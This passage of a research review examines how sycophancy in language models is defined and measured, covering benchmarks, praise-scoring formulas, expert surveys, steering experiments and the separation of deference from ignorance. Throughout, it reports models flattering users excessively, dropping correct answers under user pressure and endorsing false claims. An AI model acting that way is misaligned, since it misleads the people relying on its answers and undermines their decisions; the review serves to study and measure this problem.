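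Ye and colleagues cite figures from real use that seem to support testing over several turns. Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 18% of those in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Pushback may not explain the whole difference, because the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, and users may also push back more on that subject.

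BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, gives the model a false theorem to prove and counts a reply as sycophantic if it accepts the theorem. The user implies that the theorem is true but expresses no other opinion. A model may accept the theorem because it lacks the ability to spot the error. Asking separately whether the theorem is true would help to identify these cases, since a model that calls it false when asked neutrally but "proves" it on request has detected the problem. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* uses contradictory problems in a similar way and reports sycophantic behaviour by GPT 5.2 (High) on 36.03% of them.

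### Tests of validation and praise

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels and life decisions, which have no answer key. Myra Cheng and colleagues designed ELEPHANT for such cases. The model receives requests for advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A second language model, called a model judge, checks the replies for three behaviours: validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance and accepting the user's framing of the situation. The researchers compare the rates with those in human replies. For a fourth measure, they present a conflict from each side in separate conversations and count how often the model clears both parties of blame.

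Comparing a model's answers with human ones means that ordinary kindness isn't automatically counted as sycophancy, but the result depends on which humans are chosen. Strangers on a forum may be blunter than a friend or counsellor. Vague guidance may also reflect real uncertainty, because the model has heard only one side of the story. Telling both parties to a dispute that they were not at fault is harder to excuse, though each account may stress different facts, and the model has only that account to go on.

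Results on ELEPHANT can contradict results on factual tests. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. SycEval compared only three models, so this is weak evidence of a general conflict. Ye and colleagues also note that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, although OpenAI had reported changes to reduce its sycophancy.

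ELEPHANT doesn't measure praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, published a test in June that compares the praise in a reply with the amount the situation warrants. A model judge rates the intensity of each sentence of praise, and the ratings add up to the observed praise P. The warranted praise W depends on the quality of the user's contribution V and the ability E that one would expect of that user, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

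W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

As before, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The researchers fitted α, β₀ and β₁ to human judgements. They computed the excess separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, then combined the three with weights. For example, if α = 1, β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 3, and the user correctly solves an easy sum, so V = 1, then W is about 0.80 for a small child with an expected ability of 0.2 and about 0.30 for an engineer with an expected ability of 0.95. The same reply with praise of 0.7 has no excess for the child and an excess of 0.40 for the engineer.

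Excessive praise appeared in 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Sonnet 4.6's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning but 0.3% on chemistry. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because a correct chemistry answer has a quality of 1, while a moral argument gets a graded mark that may be much lower, which reduces the praise it warrants. Observed praise also adds up over sentences without limit, but warranted praise can't exceed α, so a long reply has more chances to exceed the warranted amount.

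People can recognise excessive praise, but not very precisely. Agreement on whether praise was excessive, corrected for chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.742 between two of the researchers, 0.581 between two experienced schoolteachers who knew nothing about the scoring system, and 0.454 on average between teachers and researchers. The formula's scores separated excessive from warranted praise with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for GPT-5.4 as a general-purpose judge.

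### Four hard cases

The tests disagree most about replies that please the user without misleading anyone. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a definition meant to settle such cases. A reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user expresses or implies a belief, preference, assumption or self-image.
2. The model's response shifts towards it.
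3. The shift damages "epistemic integrity", for example by weakening the factual basis, leaving a doubtful premise unexamined or omitting a needed correction.

Other researchers use broader definitions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy for its experiments as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, label lavish praise of the user as sycophantic whether or not the user is right.

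| Case | Under the three conditions | Where it may still count |
|---|---|---|
| The user solves a problem and the model truthfully calls the solution brilliant | Not sycophantic, because the praise has grounds | *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* |
| The user voices a reasonable opinion and the model politely agrees | Not sycophantic, if the model would have agreed anyway | Tests that count mirrored opinions |
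| The user corrects a mistake and the model adopts the correction | Not sycophantic, if the user gave a good reason | SycEval, as progressive sycophancy |
| The user wants a yellow kitchen and the model calls it a lovely idea | Not sycophantic, unless the reply hides something the user needs to know | Definitions based on active affirmation |

The correction is the hardest of these cases. The model should change its answer if the user supplies a proof, but if the user merely insists and happens to be right, the model ends up correct for a bad reason. Li and colleagues distinguish revising an answer in response to better evidence from conceding to repeated pressure, and they list independence among the things a reply can damage. Their definition could therefore count a change to the right answer as sycophantic. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* makes a simpler distinction, measuring whether a model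 accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

The three conditions are also hard to apply to a single reply. A "shift" is a difference from what the model would otherwise have said, so a tester needs a second reply to the same question without the user's cue. The third condition is broad and covers whether a reply includes all the relevant alternatives, so a strict annotator could fault the praise of the yellow kitchen for not mentioning white. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) similarly notes that testing for social sycophancy requires judging when warmth or validation is warranted.

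Legislators have instead defined sycophancy by its consequences. California's bill SB 1119, as Ye and colleagues quote it, covers behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". A tester can't tell from a transcript alone whether a reply does this, because the definition depends on what happens to the user.

### What experts call sycophantic

Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all the researchers (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. On average, they gave the highest rating to switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back. They disagreed considerably about the other behaviours.

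The reliability of one expert's ratings was only 0.184, although the reliability of the group average was 0.960. These figures are consistent, because averaging many raters cancels out individual differences. For k raters with individual reliability r, the reliability of their average is

R = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With k = 106 and r = 0.184, this gives 0.960. The average ranking can therefore be stable even if individual researchers disagree widely with each other. Some of the disagreement may be about how harshly to rate rather than which behaviours qualify, since the statistic also falls when one researcher consistently gives higher ratings than another.

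Experts rated explicit and subtle support for the user's position about equally, at 1.13 and 1.20. For behaviour towards the user as a person, explicit forms averaged 1.15 and subtle ones 0.14. Ye and colleagues conclude that experts recognise flattery mainly when it is explicit, but the wording of the items could also explain the gap. The explicit items included "unwarranted" praise and affirming feelings whether or not this was appropriate, so the fault was part of the description. The subtle items included mirroring the user's communication style and a generally positive tone, which may be appropriate. Experts might have rated mirroring higher if it too had been described as "unwarranted".

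### One disposition or several

Combining these behaviours into one sycophancy score assumes they occur together. Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate causes inside models, mainly Qwen3-30B, with checks on smaller Qwen and Llama models. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and kept only those the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They labelled repeating a user's false claim as sycophantic agreement, repeating a true claim as genuine agreement, and praise as a separate category.

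A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers used these states in three steps:

1. They averaged the states for examples with a behaviour and for examples without it. The difference between the averages, w, gives a direction for that behaviour.
2. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
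3. While the model processed new questions, they added a multiple of w to its state h, so that h′ = h + αw, and counted how often each behaviour occurred.

The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in early layers (similarity of about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2. Adding the sycophantic agreement direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.63 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the other behaviours by at most 1.02 points. Adding the praise direction changed praise by 9.34 points on average and the other behaviours by at most 0.42.

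The evidence for separating praise from agreement is stronger than the evidence for separating the two kinds of agreement. Before any intervention, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so a general push towards agreement would have increased only sycophantic agreement. The researchers tested the direction for genuine agreement by subtracting it, and a general push towards disagreement would have lowered only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

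Harder questions provide a better check because the rate of sycophantic agreement can rise or fall. On a set of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs before any intervention. The direction for sycophantic agreement still affected its target 4.5 times as much as it affected the other behaviours, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. On SYCON Bench, the sycophantic direction made the model concede 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine one. The two directions increased the number of reversals by more similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

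Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used system prompts to make Gemma-2 agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The three kinds of reply were hard to tell apart from the text, but the model's internal states separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. The system prompts alone could have caused this separation, so the researchers also used situations without such prompts and still separated the three kinds with 96.7% accuracy. The internal states for all three shared one dominant direction and differed in weaker components.

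Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, argue that sycophancy and conformity arise from the same competition between social pressure and knowledge. They gave 15 models questions in which either one authoritative user or three other agents endorsed a wrong answer. Models that conceded more often to the user also conformed more often to the group (R² = 0.31). The correlation is about 0.56, but with only 15 models its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.06 to 0.83. Gaps in a model's knowledge could also raise both rates, because both come from the same kind of question.

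Zhang and Chen then measured the two competing signals in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B. L is the score that a model computes for an answer before converting scores to probabilities:

S = L(wrong answer, with pressure) − L(wrong answer, without pressure)

I = L(right answer, without pressure) − L(wrong answer, without pressure)

S measures the push from the social cue, and I the model's initial preference for the right answer. The theory holds that a model concedes when S is greater than I. A straight boundary fitted to the two signals classified 72.57% to 89.94% of the outcomes correctly, depending on the model. But subtracting I from S leaves

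S − I = L(wrong answer, with pressure) − L(right answer, without pressure)

If the pressure doesn't change the right answer's score, this quantity is positive exactly when the wrong answer scores higher, which is also when the model would choose it. Much of the predictive success could therefore follow from the definitions.

Their other evidence is that user pressure and group pressure shifted the internal states in similar directions. In two-dimensional plots, the angle between the shifts was acute for all three models, but two random directions in a plane form an acute angle half the time. The shifts looked closely aligned in Llama and Qwen, but in InternLM3 they ran mainly along different axes. Both kinds of pressure also put a wrong answer into the prompt, so the shared part of the shifts may be a response to the mention of that answer rather than to the pressure. The bare-mention control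 described in the previous section would test this.

These findings are compatible because Zhang and Chen did not study praise. A model might have one tendency to adopt answers from a user or a group and a separate tendency to praise. Agreement and praise could also have separate directions inside each model and still be correlated across models, since training that rewards pleasing replies could increase both.

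Finding out whether a model's score on one sycophancy test predicts its scores on others would require giving several tests to the same large set of models and correlating the results. *Syco-bench* gives models four short tests of whether they side with the user against a friend, mirror the user's position, favour ideas attributed to the user and play along with delusions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* runs factual, opinion and ELEPHANT tests on models at different stages of training. No published study appears to correlate SycEval, SYCON Bench, ELEPHANT and a praise test over one set of models. Until one does, a low score on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others.

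### Do people perceive it as sycophancy?

Dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise given for advantage. Most research on language models ignores the motive, which nobody can observe, and measures outputs instead. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that this leaves out the people whom the model supposedly flatters. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. One study used human raters, but to judge overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers who don't measure perception use a term such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

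Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, answer this objection with a questionnaire for people who read a conversation between a user and a chatbot. They began with 30 statements drawn from dictionaries and earlier research. In the first study, 291 people rated chatbots in conversations about stress, and the researchers cut the list to 16 statements. The second study, also with 291 people, reduced it to eight, and a third study tested this version on 295 new people and new conversations. Readers rate each statement from 1 to 5. The statements form three facets:

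- Uncritical Agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question the user's assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to take part.

The facets correlated with one another, and a three-factor model fitted the third study's data better than a one-factor model. A general factor accounted for an estimated 70% of the variance in total scores in the second study and 61% in the third. People therefore perceive both a common quality and distinct facets in these conversations. Readers who rated a chatbot higher on Obsequiousness tended to trust it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies), while those who rated it higher on Excitement tended to trust it more (0.24 and 0.25).

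The main test of validity compared chatbots instructed to agree and flatter with chatbots instructed to challenge the user. In the second study, the agreeable chatbots averaged 4.09 on the whole scale and the challenging ones 2.70. In the third, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92. All three facets separated the groups, though Excitement did so much less clearly. This test is easy to pass because the scale's statements, such as "Disagreed with A's points" (scored in reverse), closely resemble the instructions. It doesn't show that the scale can rank ordinary chatbots, which differ far less.

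The scale measures how a conversation looks to an outside reader, regardless of whether the user was right. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the chatbot simply agrees, a reader could give it the maximum score for Uncritical Agreement. Rehani and colleagues suggest that users may notice sycophancy less than outside readers do, because agreement seems appropriate to someone who already thinks they are right. Perception is therefore a poor substitute for checking the facts, since a misled user may notice nothing.

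Rehani and colleagues also had three language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic apply the scale to 838 conversations, once each. All three models separated the agreeable chatbots from the challenging ones more sharply than people had. On Excitement, human readers in the second study rated the two kinds of chatbot only 0.42 points apart (3.93 against 3.51), while the OpenAI model rated them 2.16 points apart (4.92 against 2.76). The models may have based their ratings of every statement on one overall judgment, which would hide the differences between facets that the human studies had found.

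## Separating deference to the user from ignorance

A model that says Australia's capital is Canberra, then switches to Sydney because the user insists, has abandoned an answer it can easily reach. If it accepts a user's answer to a logic puzzle it can't solve, it had no reliable answer to abandon. Most sycophancy tests count both as concessions. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) call a concession "deference" when the model could not reliably solve the problem by itself. Deference in this sense resembles informational influence in people, who follow others when they are unsure of the facts. Developers need to distinguish the two kinds of concession because training a model to keep its answer when a user disagrees won't help it solve the puzzle.

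Their benchmark has 200 questions in English on common facts, reasoning problems, open questions and mental health. The model first answers each question without pressure. The user then pushes one answer in three further messages. For factual questions and reasoning problems, this answer is always wrong. Of the 13 kinds of pressure, one is plain repetition, eight add a fallacious argument, such as a claim that everyone agrees, and four add an expression of emotion.

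Eight models took these tests in September 2026 with reasoning switched off: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. Sonnet 5 and Luna also took them at maximum reasoning effort. Two model judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the 103,939 replies. In a sample of 120 replies on which the judges agreed, the majority of three human annotators gave the same label as the judges for 118. The main score is the share of conversations that end with the model endorsing the pushed answer, excluding those in which it had already endorsed that answer before any pressure.

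### The cost of checking a claim

Some wrong answers are much easier to refute than others. For logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues define the verification cost of a pushed answer a as the fewest clues that together rule it out:

cost(a) = the size of the smallest set of clues that contradicts a

In one puzzle, five clues determine the nationality, colour and pet that belong to each of three houses. If the user says that the Swede's colour is red, a single clue refutes this, because it assigns white to the Swede. If the user says that the Dane owns the dog, refuting the claim takes at least four clues. The number of clues needed depends on the claim, so the same puzzle can be used for both easy and hard questions.

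The benchmark has twelve such pairs. The shallow question in each pair has a cost of 1, and the deep one a cost of 4, 8, 12 or 16. All eight models conceded more often on the deep questions, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points. The pooled concession rate was 6.4% at a cost of 1 and 48.0% at a cost of 12 or 16.

Deep questions are usually harder both to solve and to check. Systems of linear equations help separate these difficulties, because solving for eight unknowns takes a long calculation, but substituting the user's numbers into one equation is usually enough to expose a wrong solution. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of these systems, yet it endorsed the user's wrong solution at the end of only 1.2% of conversations. This is consistent with the idea that models are less likely to endorse a wrong answer when it is easy to check. However, Luna endorsed the wrong solution at some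 point in 27.6% of conversations and nearly always withdrew its endorsement later, so the final score understates how often it deferred to the user.

### What explains the concessions

The table shows the pooled results for the eight models without reasoning. When no answer can be checked, Yang and colleagues ask whether agreeing with the user would break a guardrail, their term for a rule the model learned in training.

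| Type of question | Example | What could hold the model back | Concession rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored fact | The capital of France | One lookup | 1.3% |
| Shallow puzzle | The Swede's colour | One clue | 6.4% |
| Deep puzzle | The Dane's pet | 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Unknowable quantity | The exact number of stars in a certain galaxy | Training to be truthful | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Abortion law | Training to stay neutral | 13.1% |
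| Personal choice | A warm bath or a slow walk | No check or rule | 77.0% |

The 77.0% is not an error rate, because a model that endorses a warm bath has told the user nothing false. Whether endorsing it counts as sycophancy depends on the definition, as with the yellow kitchen in the previous section.

To compare the influence of task, model and pressure, Yang and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts whether the model concedes. They measured its fit with McFadden's R²:

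R² = 1 − ln L(full model) / ln L(constant rate)

L is the probability that each version assigns to the observed outcomes, so R² is 0 if the factors predict those outcomes no better than a single overall rate. The full regression had an R² of 0.523. Removing task type and its interactions lowered this by 0.485, removing model family by 0.139 and removing pressure tactic by 0.009. The three drops add up to more than 0.523 because an interaction between two factors, such as task and model, counts towards the drop for each.

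These figures depend on the choice of questions. If a benchmark asked only about capital cities, task type would explain almost nothing. The figure for pressure measures only the effect of the sentence added before the wrong answer, because every conversation repeated that answer in the same words. The regression also sorted the 13 tactics into three groups, which hides some differences between tactics. Models conceded in 17.4% of conversations when the user said that everyone else agreed, and in 9.1% when the user said that the model must either agree or not care about helping.

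### The same models with two different scores

Because the rates differ so much by task, an overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. If type k makes up a share w_k of the test and has a concession rate r_k, then

overall score = Σ w_k × r_k

The overall score depends on the mix of questions as well as on the models. With the pooled rates, a test of 80% anchored facts, 10% deep puzzles and 10% personal choices gives a score of 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 29.7 + 0.1 × 77.0, or 11.7%. The same models score 52.4% on a test of 20% facts, 20% deep puzzles and 60% personal choices.

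The mix can also change which model looks more sycophantic:

| | Facts | Deep puzzles | Personal choices | 80/10/10 test | 20/20/60 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 1.3% | 29.7% | 77.0% | 11.7% | 52.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3.6% | 35.9% | 61.5% | 12.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4% | 12.5% | 91.0% | 10.7% | 57.2% |

MiniMax-M3 concedes more than Luna on facts and puzzles but less on personal choices.

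The mix matters even within a single type of question. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models for moral verdicts on 240 short stories, sampling each verdict 21 times. They then compared conversations in which the user fairly confidently stated the opposite verdict with the same conversations without that line. Across ten closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the effect of the user's opinion was 39.7 percentage points larger on stories where at least 4 of the 21 samples had gone against the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed.

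For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten stories nearest an even split, 17.5 points on the unanimous ones and 25.5 points overall. The overall figure therefore greatly understates the effect on close questions. But unanimous stories made up most of the test, and they contributed about half of the total effect for the three models that this opinion moved most. Many of the concessions therefore occurred where the model had seemed sure, although a model that gives the other verdict up to 13% of the time could plausibly produce 21 matching samples.

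### Whether the model can solve the problem

Yang and colleagues also separated the two kinds of concession directly. For each conversation about a puzzle, they checked how often the same model had answered the same question correctly, before any pressure, in the other 12 conversations. They classed the puzzle as solvable for that model if the model was right in at least 80% of them and unsolvable if it was right in at most 20%, and left out the cases in between.

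On deep puzzles, the models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve (11 of 310) and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not (114 of 321). Of these 125 concessions, 114 were therefore deference. Claude Sonnet 5 conceded in 1 of 80 conversations about puzzles it could solve and 13 of 24 about puzzles it could not.

When a model correctly answered a puzzle it usually failed, it still conceded in 38.6% of conversations, about as often as when its first answer was wrong (34.7%). A test that treats one correct answer as proof of knowledge will therefore count some lucky guesses as knowledge the model abandoned. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly again after the options are swapped. On a question with four options, this lowers the chance of passing by random guessing from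 1 in 4 to 1 in 16.

If models concede on hard puzzles out of ignorance, they should stop conceding once they can work out the answer. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1% of deep puzzles before any pressure, up from 24.4%, and its concession rate on these puzzles fell from 12.5% to zero. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 100%, up from 69.9%, and its concession rate fell from 19.2% to zero. Part of Sonnet 5's fall comes from missing data, because it ran out of tokens on some of the largest problems. In conversations that it completed under both settings, its concession rate fell by 7.8 points.

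Luna endorsed 91.0% of personal choices without reasoning and 89.6% with it, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that reasoning made the models more stubborn in general. Sonnet 5's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, so reasoning seems to have done more in that model than supply missing answers.

Ignorance doesn't explain every concession, though. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) examines conversations in which the user assumes something false. In a separate question, two models had to choose between the false assumption and its correction. Both chose the correction more than 98% of the time overall, and more than 95% for conversations in which they had conceded immediately. This question is easier than the conversation because it shows the correction next to the error, and a guess would be right half the time.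 Even so, these rates are too high for ignorance to explain many of the concessions.

### Conformity as a function of uncertainty

Sorting questions into solvable and unsolvable discards everything in between. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, treated uncertainty as a matter of degree and asked how the chance of conforming changes with it. They tested GPT-5.4 and six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters on questions about medicine, economics and business:

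1. The model answered each question 100 times at temperature 1 (50 times for GPT-5.4), and the researchers computed how widely its choices were spread.
2. The model then chose among four options, one of which was correct.
3. A follow-up message introduced a fifth option, always wrong, and asked the model to choose between this and its own answer.
4. The researchers fitted a curve relating the chance of switching to the spread found in step 1.

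They measured the spread by entropy, where p(a) is the share of samples that chose option a:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Entropy is 0 bits if every sample agrees, about 0.47 if they split 90 to 10, 1 if they split evenly between two options and 2 if they split evenly among four. The curve is a logistic regression:

P(switch) = σ(β₀ + β₁H)

The value at H = 0 is the switching rate under apparent certainty, which Guo and colleagues call pure sycophancy. The slope β₁ measures how quickly switching rises with uncertainty. The table gives the observed switching rates, averaged over the seven models.

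| Questions | All | H = 0 | H above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The averages don't show how much the models differ. On economics, Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the questions with zero entropy and 77.2% of the others. On business questions, Olmo 3.1 32B switched slightly less often when it was uncertain (4.6%) than when it was not (4.9%).

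Uncertainty clearly matters in most of these models, but ignoring it inflated the average score by only 2 to 3 points. Most switching happened at zero entropy. A model that makes the same mistake 100 times has zero entropy, so these "certain" questions can include ones that the model can't solve. Yang and colleagues instead sorted puzzles by whether the model got them right. This difference reduces the apparent conflict with the finding that most concessions on deep puzzles were deference.

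"Pure sycophancy" is also a strong term for what happened in step 3, because the message in the main test only asked the model to consider another option and didn't indicate that the user believed it. A model might switch because the new option looked better than the four it had seen. Models did switch more, even at zero entropy, when the wrong options were ones they had often chosen themselves. The user's influence shows up only in a further comparison, where the message said "I believe" the new answer or attributed it to a physician or a panel of economists. Switching generally rose with the claimed expertise. On economics questions, attributing the answer to experts raised Mistral's and Qwen's switching rates at zero entropy, whereas GPT-5.4 switched more only when it was uncertain.

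*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* explains why firmly held answers should be harder to move by weighing the pressure against the model's initial preference, much as Zhang and Chen did. If â is the model's own answer and x the suggested one, the model's lead is

lead = ln p(â) − ln p(x)

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks this lead. By definition, the model can adopt x only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 1. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the suggested one 0.10 has a lead of about 2.08 and keeps its answer. A model with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 has a lead of 0.51 and concedes. The suggestion influenced both equally, and a raw concession rate would call only one of them sycophantic.

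The account fits the results for small open models when the suggestion came in the same message as the question. The released versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo-2 7B conceded far less on the fifth of the questions where their lead was largest. The account fits much less well when the user disagreed after the model had answered. OLMo-2 then conceded on every one of its firmest answers, the Llama and Mistral models on nearly all of theirs, and Qwen2.5 on about a quarter. The models had answered all these questions correctly, so for most of them, conceding in conversation had little to do with doubt. By contrast, the eight newer models in the study by Yang and colleagues conceded at most 3.6% of the time on simple facts.

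### Knowledge and concession in six languages

Comparing languages offers another way to separate knowledge from concession, since a model may know an answer in English but not in Japanese. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5.4 mini the same questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. They used 100 questions about common misconceptions and 100 on academic subjects. After each answer, the user objected in one of four ways without proposing another answer. The results fall into four cells:

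| First answer | Kept after the objection | Changed after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Robust | True sycophancy |
| Wrong | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

Models that change their answers at similar rates can differ in how many of those changes are true sycophancy. Llama changed its answer in 64.6% of trials on misconceptions, and Qwen in 52.1% of trials on academic subjects. True sycophancy accounted for about 36% of Llama's changes and 54% of Qwen's.

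Qwen was most accurate in English, where it also abandoned correct answers most often. On misconceptions, it got 70% right in English and then dropped 64.3% of those correct answers under pressure, compared with 60% and 10.4% in Japanese. On academic subjects, it got 73% right in English and dropped 62.7% of those, compared with 52% and 25.5% in Japanese.

Lucky guesses affect the matrix, because it counts a single correct answer as competence, but they can't explain this result. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Llama's average accuracy of 50.2% on academic subjects would mean that it knew about 34% of the answers and guessed another 17% correctly, so a third of its "competent" answers would be luck. Lucky guesses should be most common in the languages a model knows worst. If models drop these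 guesses easily, as they did on the deep puzzles, those languages should show the most true sycophancy, but Qwen showed the opposite.

One possible explanation is that Qwen responds more strongly to any instruction in English, including "please reconsider". The translated objection may also be more or less forceful in Japanese, in which case the test lacks measurement invariance, meaning it doesn't measure the same thing in both languages. The pattern is also not well established beyond Qwen. In an additional statistical check by Pokharel and Agrawal, the 95% interval was consistent with no association between accuracy and true sycophancy for five of the six combinations of model and question set. The exception was Llama on misconceptions.

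The label "uninformed deference" is misleading for some of these trials. The user named no alternative, so the model had no answer to defer to, and in 40 to 45% of the trials in this cell it switched from a wrong answer to the correct one.

### Is silent deference still a fault?

Someone could object that this distinction is too lenient on models. If a model can't solve a puzzle but replies that the user is right about the dog, the user will probably assume it has checked the answer, even though its agreement confirms nothing if it would have agreed to the cat just as readily. Li and colleagues' proposed definition supports this objection, because it depends on whether the user's view has displaced the model's independent judgement and doesn't require a factual error. By that definition, silent deference could be sycophantic even when the user is right.

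The objection is a good reason not to treat deference as harmless, but it doesn't justify merging deference with the abandonment of known answers, because the two faults differ. A model should keep an answer it can reach, at least when the user gives no new reason to drop it. If it can't reach an answer, it should say so. The next section takes up the separate question of how far it should then move towards the user's view.

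The 35.5% concession rate on unsolvable puzzles doesn't measure how often the models admitted they didn't know the answer. The grading rules count a full concession whenever a model accepts the user's answer, even with a hedge such as "probably", but not when it says it can't determine the answer.

A test can partly separate deference from ignorance by letting the model answer "Uncertain". Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite 12,165 questions drawn from Chinese web searches. The models had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". With reasoning on, Qwen-Plus answered "Uncertain" to 9.5% of the questions when the user expressed no view. When the user stated a wrong belief, by writing "I think the answer is Yes" (or "No") and asking what the model thought, 56.1% of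 those uncertain answers changed to the user's wrong answer, even though "Uncertain" was still an option. For Doubao the figure was 39.8%.

All three models switched from an uncertain answer to the user's wrong answer more often with reasoning on than with it off. The contrast with the puzzles makes sense because a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, while reasoning cannot recover a fact that the model never learned, and the prompt prohibited web searches.

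Telling the models not to accommodate the user had mixed effects. With reasoning on, the instruction cut Qwen-Plus's rate of moving from "Uncertain" to the user's wrong answer by 18.2 points. But it also made Doubao without reasoning switch more often from a correct answer to "Uncertain", by 9.4 points. A score that counted only agreement with the user's error would not reflect these switches.

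## When a model should change its answer

A model that never conceded would get a perfect score on most sycophancy tests, but users could never correct its mistakes. A test that penalises bad concessions therefore needs a standard for when a change of answer is right. Some researchers use Bayesian updating to calculate how far a model's confidence should move, given its initial confidence and the strength of the new evidence. Others use signal detection theory to compare how often a model concedes to users who are right with how often it concedes to users who are wrong.

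### What a user's word is worth

A user's statement is evidence if people are more likely to make it when it is true. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, Bayes' rule says:

odds of A after = odds of A before × P(user says B | A is true) / P(user says B | B is true)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 80%, which means odds of 4 to 1. The user says the answer is B, and users are three times as likely to say this when B is true as when A is true. The odds of A fall to about 1.33 to 1, a probability of about 57%. The model should keep A but sound much less sure of it. If it had started at 60%, the odds would fall from 1.5 to 1 to 0.5 to 1, a probability of about 33%, and the model should switch to B.

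The result depends on the model's calibration. If only 60% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, it should have started from 60% and switched answers. An overconfident model that follows the rule exactly can therefore still keep too many wrong answers, and an underconfident one will give up too many right ones.

The result also depends on how often the user is right. With two options, a user who is right with probability r is r / (1 − r) times as likely to say B when B is true as when A is true.

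| User's accuracy | Strength of the evidence | 80% in A becomes | 60% in A becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 75% | 3 | 57% | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 31% | 14% |

The model should switch whenever the user's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Repetition adds little evidence, because someone who believes B will probably repeat it whether or not it is true. If the model counted a second "It's B" as fresh evidence, it would multiply the odds of its original answer by one third again, lower its confidence in that answer to 31% and switch for no good reason.

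### Advice of stated reliability

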